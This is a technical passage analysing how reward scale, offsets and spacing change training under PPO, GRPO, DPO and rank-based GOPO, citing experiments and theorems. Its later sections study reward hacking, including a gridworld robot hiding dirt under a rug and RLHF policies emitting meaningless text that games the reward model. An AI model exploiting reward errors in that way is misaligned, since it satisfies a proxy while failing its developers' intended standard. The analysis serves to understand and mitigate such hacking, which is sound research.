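If the reference model favours the worse response by ten to one, a gap of 1 raises the better response's probability only to 0.21, while a gap of 3 raises it to 0.67. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a flexible enough policy, the DPO loss also has its minimum at 0.21 in the first case. Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO no longer optimises the same objective as RLHF in such cases therefore seems too strong. The optimum is the same, but it does not favour the response annotators prefer, as one might have expected it to.

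A developer may change the scale without noticing. For example, replacing a reward model fitted to hasty annotators with one fitted to careful annotators weakens the penalty if β stays the same. Multiplying β by the same factor as the reward restores the optimum. (How a weaker penalty affects reward hacking is a separate question.)

Scale also affects the size of the training steps. In a plain policy gradient without a penalty, tripling the reward has the same effect as tripling the learning rate. The Adam optimiser cancels most of this effect because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. PPO's clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage and on the probability ratio, so scaling the reward doesn't change the clipping limits, but larger steps reach them sooner. Wu and colleagues found that clipping helped P3O more at higher learning rates, which fits this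 explanation.

Once the critic's predictions have tripled along with the reward, its squared error is nine times as large, but the policy loss is only three times as large. If the policy and critic share layers and are trained on the policy loss plus η times the critic loss, the critic then has more influence on the shared layers. Cutting η to a third of its value would restore the balance.

Developers often normalise to limit such effects. They may divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, or shift and rescale the advantages so that each batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The batch version removes a common factor and a common offset, but not offsets that differ between prompts. Neither version necessarily restores the strength of the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes the usual practice of folding the penalty into the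 reward before PPO or RLOO computes its advantages. Normalising afterwards rescales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so tripling the reward still triples its weight relative to the penalty.

### How GRPO removes both

Adding f(x) to every score in a GRPO group raises the group mean by f(x), so the differences from the mean do not change. The cancellation is exact in every batch and needs no learning. The group mean includes the response under evaluation, which the usual proof about baselines does not allow, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this costs only a constant factor. If b is the average of the other G − 1 rewards in the group, then

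rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − b)

Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update in a group of eight is therefore 7/8 of the true policy gradient.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, because tripling the rewards triples both the numerator and the standard deviation. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails for extremely small rewards. GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage, so tripling the rewards doesn't change the balance between the advantage and the penalty either.

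GRPO's advantages stay the same even if the reward is multiplied by a different positive factor on each prompt. This can be a problem, because changing the relative scale of rewards across prompts can change the policy ordering. Suppose a developer triples the reward on safety-critical prompts so that they count for more when the policy has to trade them off against others. The tripling has no effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards.

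### What the division distorts

For a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation on a prompt with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives the prompt a weight of 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their proposed variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and a separate normalisation by response length.

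With large groups, the weighting amounts to a different objective. Instead of the average success rate, GRPO maximises the average of

2 arcsin √p

because the slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick credit the result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The new objective can order policies differently. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems 80 per cent of the time, and another solves them 60 and 99 per cent of the time. The first has the higher average success rate, 80 against 79.5 per cent, but the second has the higher average under the arcsine formula, 2.36 against 2.21. The two objectives agree on the best policy if some policy can solve every problem every time, but they may not if improving on one problem means getting worse at another.

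A single group shows how large the effect is in practice. If k of G responses are correct, the size of the GRPO update is

√(k(G − k)) / G

times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. This factor is the group's standard deviation, and without the division it would be squared. With one correct response in eight, the factor is 66 per cent of its value for an even split, or 44 per cent without the division. The division therefore makes the updates from hard problems less small, but it doesn't make them larger than those from problems of medium difficulty.

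Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on each. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient from problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because the attempts in groups at these extremes often all succeed or all fail, which gives no gradient. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the simulated problems had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each problem had its own one-parameter policy, so improving on one could not harm another. The division also at least doubles every update, since the standard deviation of these rewards never exceeds 0.5, and larger steps may explain some of the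 gap.

Normalisation can also amplify noise in a reward model's fine-grained scores. A group with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 gets advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as a group with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, even if the differences of 0.01 are only noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the error in a prompt's normalised update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance.

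The division also changes where training settles under the KL penalty. In the earlier example, two equally likely responses have scores of 1 and 0, and β = 1. If GRPO uses groups of eight and the exact gradient of the penalty, then without the division it settles where the better response has a probability of about 0.71, slightly below the optimum of 0.731 because of the factor of 7/8. With the division, it settles at about 0.91. Tripling the reward would leave the 0.91 unchanged, but neither reward would lead to its optimum under the formula for π*.

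### Whether to keep the division

Ge and colleagues argue that the division is useful because it adapts the step size to each prompt. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance, so larger steps are safe where the variance is low. Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence bound than the plain policy gradient whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. These assumptions include that prompts do not interfere with each other and that gradients are exact, which rules out the sampling noise that *RAGEN-2* analyses.

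The experimental evidence is mixed. On two maths benchmarks, Ge and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better when they divided by each prompt's standard deviation than when they divided by one global value or not at all. At 7 billion parameters, the methods were not statistically distinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Two runs without the length and standard-deviation terms reached final accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, and the standard version reached 0.526, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO substantially shortened incorrect answers, but it removes both terms, and the length term is the more likely cause.

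Removing the division can also do harm when developers add several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using one reward for correctness and another for format. With the division, 76 per cent of the model's outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. Without it, none did, although average accuracy fell only from 30.2 to 29.3 per cent. Normalising each reward separately gave the best results, 81 per cent for format and 32.8 per cent for accuracy. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation removes only the common scale, so the relative scale of the two rewards still matters.

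GRPO's estimates have another bias, which keeping the division does not correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers training that discards unanimous groups. Every remaining group of eight contains at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 12.5 per cent, even if the problem's success rate is 5 per cent. A correct response to such a problem should have a normalised advantage of about 4.4, but it gets at most 2.6. On very easy problems, correct responses get too high an advantage.

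*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives direct evidence that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can change the final policy. It studies a reward with a diversity bonus, under which training settles on a mixture of two answers. The division moved the predicted mixture by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. In groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so GRPO ignores every order-preserving change to the reward, including nonlinear ones.

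### Which updates stay the same

The table below shows how adding a per-prompt offset or tripling the reward affects each algorithm. It assumes a KL penalty with a fixed β, and that GRPO keeps this penalty outside the advantage. "Expected" means the first update averaged over the policy's responses, and "sampled" means the first update from one batch. Without a KL penalty, tripling the reward would not change the optimum in any row except possibly the last, because DPO's loss has β built in.

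DPO does not use reward scores when people supply the labels. The DPO row therefore describes the online version in Wu et al., which labels y₁ as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Tripling a reward gap of 1 raises this probability from 73 to 95 per cent, so some labels change.

| Algorithm | Offset: expected | Offset: sampled | Offset: optimum | Tripling: expected | Tripling: sampled | Tripling: optimum |
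|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Same | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| PPO with a critic | Same at λ = 1, otherwise changes until the critic adapts | Changes until the critic adapts | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GRPO without division | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GRPO with division | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, but not π* |
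| DPO with labels from the reward | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes if a label changes | Changes |

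## Spacing: rewards that rank responses alike but separate them differently

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt, or multiplying all scores by the same positive number, preserves the relative distances between them. Many other changes preserve only the order of the scores. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, increases the gaps between high scores relative to those between low scores. Such changes can greatly affect training, and the usual test of a reward model does not detect them.

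### Accuracy and reward variance

That test is accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues define it for a prompt x and a random pair of responses y and y′ as

accuracy = P[ sign( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) = sign( r_true(x, y) − r_true(x, y′) ) ]

The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so a tie counts as correct only if the true reward also ties. Accuracy is *on-policy* if the pairs come from the policy itself and *off-policy* if they come from an existing dataset.

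Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward:

variance = E[ ( r(x, y) − mean )² ] = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

Here the policy produces y and y′ independently, and the mean is its average reward on the prompt. The second form is half the average squared gap in reward between two of the policy's responses. Gaps between responses that the policy almost never gives barely count.

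Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Two other reward functions keep this order but change B's reward, to 0.02 in the low-B reward and 0.98 in the high-B reward. A weak policy produces A and B 49 per cent of the time each and C 2 per cent of the time. A strong policy produces A 2 per cent of the time and B and C 49 per cent each.

All three rewards have an accuracy of 1. In the table, "speed" is the initial rate at which training raises the true reward, relative to training on the true reward. The calculation assumes exact gradients, no KL penalty and one adjustable parameter per response.

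| Reward | Scores of A, B, C | Variance, weak policy | Speed, weak policy | Variance, strong policy | Speed, strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.072 | 1 |
| Low-B | 0, 0.02, 1 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.9 |
| High-B | 0, 0.98, 1 | 0.240 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The weak policy can improve most quickly by replacing A with B. The high-B reward nearly doubles the gap between those two, so training on it raises the true reward almost twice as fast as training on the true reward itself. The strong policy has to replace B with C, but the high-B reward leaves almost no gap between them for the policy to learn from.

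However, variance does not indicate how fast a policy approaches the best response. When training starts from the weak policy, the low-B reward at first raises the probability of C about twice as fast as the high-B reward, even though its variance is much lower.

### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a limit on the speed of training. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least

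constant / (average initial reward variance)^(1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The result holds for any language model that chooses tokens with the standard softmax function. It applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the reward used for training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

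The cube root comes from splitting the responses into two groups, according to whether their reward is within a threshold c of the average. Responses within c contribute at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient, since subtracting the average leaves a reward no larger than c in size. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining responses have a total probability of at most variance/c², and their contribution is at most proportional to that. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both bounds proportional to that cube root.

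A small initial gradient would matter little if it grew quickly, so the proof also bounds its growth. The variance grows at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power, so it stays small for a time of order (initial variance)^(−1/3), and the parameters hardly move during that time.

Training can take longer than this minimum. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 cuts its variance by a factor of 100, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. Without a KL penalty, though, the same training would take 10 times as long, because every gradient is a tenth as large. The proofs use a tighter bound for *tabular* policies, which have a separate parameter for each response to each prompt. That bound grows with the inverse square root of the variance, so it gives the full factor of 10.

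*MMR1* (2025) gives a guarantee in the other direction, showing that with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper uses this to justify favouring high-variance prompts during training. The improvement is in the training reward, so if the reward model is inaccurate, the responses may get worse.

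### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Razin and colleagues' second theorem assumes a tabular policy as well as exact gradients. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward and a very inaccurate one such that training on the accurate one increases the true reward arbitrarily more slowly.

The accurate reward gives nearly the same score to every response that the policy is likely to produce. Its variance can be arbitrarily small, which makes the time bound arbitrarily long. The inaccurate reward gives the top score to one good response and much lower scores to all others, which it ranks in the wrong order. It ranks correctly only the pairs that include the good response, which make up 0.2 per cent of all pairs when there are 1,000 possible responses.

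Training on the inaccurate reward still works because no other response initially scores above the policy's average, so none competes with the good one. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the time needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the good response's starting probability. This can still be long, since a starting probability of one in a million gives a bound in the millions.

The theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful, since a more general version allows almost any accuracy for either reward. The theorem also does not separate the effect of spacing from that of scale. One way to build the slow reward is to multiply the true reward by a tiny number, which keeps the same ranking of responses, and a developer could undo the slowdown by rescaling. The low-B and high-B rewards isolate spacing better because both run from 0 to 1.

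The third theorem, under the same assumptions, shows that the best reward depends on the starting policy. It uses two good responses and two rewards, each giving 1 to a different one of these responses and −1 to everything else. A policy that often gives the first response and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives the second response and almost never the first. All the starting policies in the theorem have the same expected true reward, so none starts out better than the others. The two rewards rank different responses highest, but the table of speeds above shows a similar reversal between rewards that share a ranking.

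### Compressing the true reward

To test these ideas, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgment because they needed a true reward they could query at will. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers.

They trained five reward models on pairs of responses labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy varied across the models, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the pairs for the other prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward by compressing the true reward while preserving its ranking of the responses to each prompt.

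| Reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then trained the policy on each reward in three separate runs of six epochs, using RLOO with two responses per prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly under the compressed reward than under less accurate learned rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward.

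This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall due to reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate rewards also usually moved less far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, for a given gain in true reward.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward across the six constructed rewards, and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy's correlation with the gain in true reward was −0.28 on-policy and −0.51 off-policy. These negative values partly reflect the design, since one of the six rewards combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

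Three repeats with a smaller Pythia model gave weaker results. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39, and for the combined measure it was 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. In the repeat with the lowest values, the learned rewards all had similar variances, so variance could barely distinguish them. Overall, the experiments support variance as a predictor of how fast the training reward rises, but only modestly for the true reward.

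### How the compression worked

To compress the reward, Razin and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts and left it unchanged on the other half. This kept the relative spacing of the responses to any one prompt the same but changed how much each prompt counted, so the policy had, in effect, almost no reward signal on half of its prompts. Other scaling factors and other shares of prompts produced similar trends.

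This makes the result less surprising, but it also means the result depends on the algorithm. RLOO keeps the factor of 0.001, whereas GRPO would remove nearly all of it by dividing by each group's standard deviation. So a GRPO run with the KL penalty outside the advantage might show little difference between the compressed and true rewards.

The normalisation also affects how to read the variances. For each reward, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and standardised the reward using the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. The total variance is therefore about 1, and the reported reward variance is the part within prompts, which is about a quarter for the true reward. The rest comes from differences between prompts' average scores. These differences inflate the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt.

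The learned rewards' early lead could therefore be partly due to scale. But Razin and colleagues report that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. They argue that when variance is low, noise can dominate the gradient estimates, and a larger scale amplifies the noise too.

### Ranking-equivalent, but not ordering-equivalent

The compressed and true rewards are ranking-equivalent for responses to the same prompt, but they are not ordering-equivalent. Suppose a change to the policy raises the true reward by 0.5 on every compressed prompt and lowers it by 0.1 on every other prompt. The average true reward rises by 0.2. Under the compressed reward, the gain shrinks to 0.0005 and the loss stays at 0.1, so the average falls by about 0.05 and the two policies are ranked in the opposite order. The slow rise in true reward may therefore come partly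 from optimizing a different objective, not only from slower learning.

Any experiment on spacing has this limitation. When each response is a single action with one score, the policy-ordering theorem implies that two rewards order all policies alike only if one is a positive constant times the other, plus an offset for each prompt. Under any policy, the variance of the first is then the square of that constant times the variance of the second. Every other change in spacing reorders some policies, so the true, low-B and high-B rewards are not ordering-equivalent either.

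These experiments show that two reward functions can rank responses alike and still train differently. They do not show this for rewards that order policies alike, for which Wan and colleagues' robot experiments with offset rewards are better evidence.

### One reward model, several language models

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models using four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for the three smallest language models, with the reward models ordered by their score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark.

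| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first in each column, although the top two for Pythia-1B differed by no more than the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three language models and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was the least accurate on their responses, and the gains in true reward were mostly small. With three larger language models, of about 3 billion parameters each, the benchmark leader had the highest average every time, though one lead was within the noise. The benchmark was therefore more useful than it appears from the first three columns.

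These reward models rank responses differently, so the experiment is about choosing a reward model, not comparing equivalent rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts all ranking errors as equally harmful, though some do no harm in policy-gradient training or even help it. Versions of accuracy that account for harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

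### Best-of-N selection

Spacing has no effect on *best-of-N* sampling, a simpler way of using a reward model. A language model writes N responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This does not update the policy, so there is no gradient for spacing to shrink.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, because the highest-scoring of any N candidates also has the highest true reward. The true, low-B and high-B rewards would always select the same candidate, and so would the compressed reward, even though it trained a policy so slowly.

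A reward model's results in best-of-N may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N on 500 prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. But when the researchers used each to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, two soon made the policy's responses worse because of reward hacking. The three may not have ranked responses identically, so spacing is only one possible cause of the difference.

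### Training on ranks alone

A developer can also remove spacing from training altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose group ordinal policy optimization, a variant of GRPO that replaces the scores in a group of G responses with their ranks:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(rankᵢ − 1) / (G − 1)

The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Any change to the reward that preserves the order of the responses leaves every update the same, even if it changes some gaps between rewards more than others.

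Averaged over the other responses that might be in the group, and leaving ties aside, a response's advantage is

2 × ( probability of beating another response − probability of losing to it )

where the other response comes from the current policy. The method therefore pushes the policy towards responses that usually beat its own present output, by whatever margin. The 10-point and 20-point rewards, which disagree about whether a reliable B is better than an even gamble between A and C, would train identical policies.

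Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Reddit post summarisation, chat and instruction following. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses. On summarisation and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps.

The validation reward averages the same score magnitudes that Choi and colleagues consider unreliable, so separate judgments of quality are more informative. In comparisons of the 8-billion-parameter models at the same training step, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's summaries to GRPO's 52 to 61 per cent of the time, and GOPO's chat responses 46 to 59 per cent of the time. On the instruction-following test, which a program can score, GOPO got higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

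Part of the gain may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and

4(G + 1) / ( 3(G − 1) )

under GOPO, which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues themselves connect this to GOPO's faster convergence and to its faster movement away from the starting model. A GRPO run with correspondingly larger advantages would help to separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of taking bigger steps.

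*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison of GOPO and GRPO. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a reward model that scores the steps of a solution. GOPO's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.1 per cent, against 36.4 for GRPO with the same scores. GOPO did better on six of the seven, but each method had only one run, so a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence that GOPO is better.

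### Are the gaps information or noise?

Suppose four responses have scores of 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, and GOPO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. GRPO treats the last three as almost equally bad. GOPO encourages the second response, and it discourages the fourth as strongly as it encourages the first. Which treatment is better depends on whether the sizes of the gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality.

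The case for keeping the gaps is that expected return depends on them and comparisons can reveal them if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if the first response above solves the user's problem and the other three fail, encouraging one of the failures wastes effort.

Choi and colleagues reply that reward models are trained to tell which response is better, and that the sizes of their score differences are noisy and poorly calibrated. Those sizes also depend partly on how careful the annotators were, which supports this argument.

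The variance results do not settle the matter. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between responses, but larger margins would speed up learning even if they did not reflect stronger preferences. GOPO also supplies its own spread and can turn pure noise into full-sized updates, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can.

Its results show that discarding the gaps did little harm, and possibly some good, with the learned reward models tested so far. They are weaker evidence about rewards with meaningful values. When Pronesti and colleagues used a reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct, GOPO averaged 36.0 per cent and GRPO 37.4. Such a reward produces many ties, and GOPO's formula gives tied responses different ranks. Their own method gives tied responses the average of their ranks. It also ranks every correct solution above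 every incorrect one and uses the step scores only to order solutions within each group. It averaged 42.1 per cent, again in a single run.

Ties between good and bad responses are a separate problem, because rescaling a reward cannot distinguish responses that it scores equally. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found that language models scoring translations one at a time often give the top score to several translations of clearly different quality, which leaves GRPO with little or no advantage to learn from. Scoring the whole group together raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent.

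Breaking ties can also speed up training when the original reward's existing preferences are correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model to stop revealing facts about chosen people. The original reward was 1 if a response contained no forbidden term and 0 otherwise. One of their replacements falls gradually as the number of forbidden terms rises, so it keeps every preference of the original and adds new ones among the responses that had all scored 0. Training with the graded rewards reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster. The original and graded rewards are not ranking-equivalent, so this speed-up comes from the additional preferences and not from spacing alone.

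## Whether equivalent rewards are hacked at different rates

Reward hacking involves two rewards: a *proxy*, on which the policy trains, and a true reward, which expresses the intended standard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a pair *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

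where J is expected return. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. No learning algorithm appears in the definition. Skalse and colleagues wanted it that way because reinforcement learning often stops at policies that are not optimal and can improve suddenly, so they ask whether any change of policy could do damage.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two, even though the true reward for those two is twice as high, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

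Even this pair becomes hackable if policies can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has 0 under the two-room proxy and 1 under the true reward, so switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such random policies are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two order policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. This is because expected return is like a tilted plane, and if the contour lines of two planes are not parallel, some direction goes up on one and down on the other.

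Ordering-equivalent rewards therefore cannot be hacked against each other. But a developer wants to know whether training will exploit one proxy sooner or more severely than another when both order policies alike and both differ from the true reward. The definition of hackability doesn't distinguish the two proxies, because any pair of policies that shows one is hackable also shows the other is. The proxies also have the same optimal policies, so any difference must come from the path training takes, where it stops, or a KL penalty.

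### Same flaw, different amounts of hacking

Suppose a policy trained on a flawed proxy reaches its highest true reward after 3,000 steps and then gets worse. With a plain policy gradient, very small steps and no KL penalty, tripling the proxy makes the policy follow the same path three times as fast, so the peak comes after 1,000 steps. At step 2,000, the policy trained on the tripled proxy is already hacking, while the other is still improving. Yet the two policies are identical when they score the same on the original proxy. Comparing them after a fixed number of steps can therefore make faster learning look like a greater tendency to hack.

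A KL penalty makes the difference permanent, because the scale of the reward affects the optimum. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is useless, B is good, and C is nonsense that exploits an error in the reward model, so their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reference model gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 39.9 per cent and C 0.1 per cent, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

| Proxy scores of A, B, C | Optimal probability of B | Optimal probability of C |
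|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.64 | 0.004 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 0, 9, 18 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All three proxies rank policies the same way. The first tripling helps because it moves the policy from A to B, but the second ruins the result.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that does depend on where training starts. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the policy worse than the base policy. To prevent hacking, the paper proposes a χ² penalty on changes from the base policy in how often each state and action is visited.

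This definition treats some equivalent rewards differently. In the two-square grid, the disguised reward orders all policies exactly as the intended reward does, but its correlation with the intended reward over the four possible moves is −0.65. So if the base policy moves at random, the disguised reward would not count as a proxy.

### The missing experiment

The cleanest test would train the same learner on one flawed reward, with and without exact potential-based shaping, and compare the amount of hacking. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. (Other bonuses would not do for the test, since an agent can hack the bonus itself, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes about the bicycle that rode in circles.)

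*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. A robot on a five-by-five grid can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or it can hide the dirt under a rug. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The proxy imitates a cheap sensor and counts squares that don't look dirty. This count starts at 20 and can reach at most 24. Osei trained a deep Q-network on changes in the proxy plus a potential-based term that rewards approaching the next piece of dirt or the bin.

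After 500 episodes, the trained policy reached a proxy score of 23 and delivered nothing. The reported totals differ by one on how many squares it dealt with, but not on the deliveries. Shaping did not prevent the hack. This is consistent with the theorem, since a term that preserves the ordering of policies also preserves any errors in that ordering. Osei writes that shaping cannot introduce a new gap between proxy and true reward. That holds for the optimal policy, but it does not establish how soon a learner finds the existing gap.

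Osei did not report a run without shaping. The paper says an unshaped learner would have struggled to find either route to reward within a practical budget. It might have hidden less dirt simply because it had learned less, so a fair comparison would measure true return at equal levels of proxy return.

It would also need more than one potential. For a learner with a table of values, Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that hacking would start earlier if the potential is high near an exploit and later if it is high along the intended route. The effect should fade once the learner has explored enough to learn both routes.

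### One reward model, several versions of its scores

The best evidence about transformed rewards comes from language models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "reward shaping" to mean applying a function to the reward model's score, without potentials. Their reward model, built from the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-2B, ranked about 70 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on good answers, then trained it with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples, using several versions of the reward model's score r.

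In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r_ref is the score of a response by the fine-tuned starting model. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons with the starting model that the trained model won, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 0 to 10. The starting model scored 4.56 on it.

| Training reward | Formula | Effect on the scores for one prompt | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
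|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | r | None | 0.10 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | (r − μ) / s | Linear | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Min-max | (r − min) / (max − min) | Linear | 66.98 | 4.88 |
| Clipped | r held between μ − s and μ + s | Creates ties | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − high r_ref) | Keeps the ranking, changes the spacing | 47.56 | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | average of σ(r − r_ref) | Keeps the ranking, changes the spacing | 70.81 | 5.06 |

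Here "high r_ref" is an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt, and the centred sigmoid averages over ten of the starting model's responses. Fu and colleagues call the centred sigmoid Preference as Reward, because σ(r − r_ref) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response is preferred to the reference response.

On the untransformed reward, the proxy score kept rising while the win rate fell. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one trained policy produced strings of technical and celestial vocabulary with almost no meaning. In a later experiment, another policy was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no comparison.

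The two linear transformations, standardising and min-max rescaling, matter most here. At any given moment they only shift the scores and multiply them by a positive number, so the standardised, min-max and untransformed rewards are ordering-equivalent. Yet the model trained on one of these rewards won two in three comparisons, while the models trained on the other two lost nearly all of theirs. Because the running statistics change during training, the equivalence holds at each step but not between an early reward and a late one. Fu and colleagues also kept the KL coefficient fixed, so the full objectives, which include the KL penalty, were not equivalent even though the rewards were.

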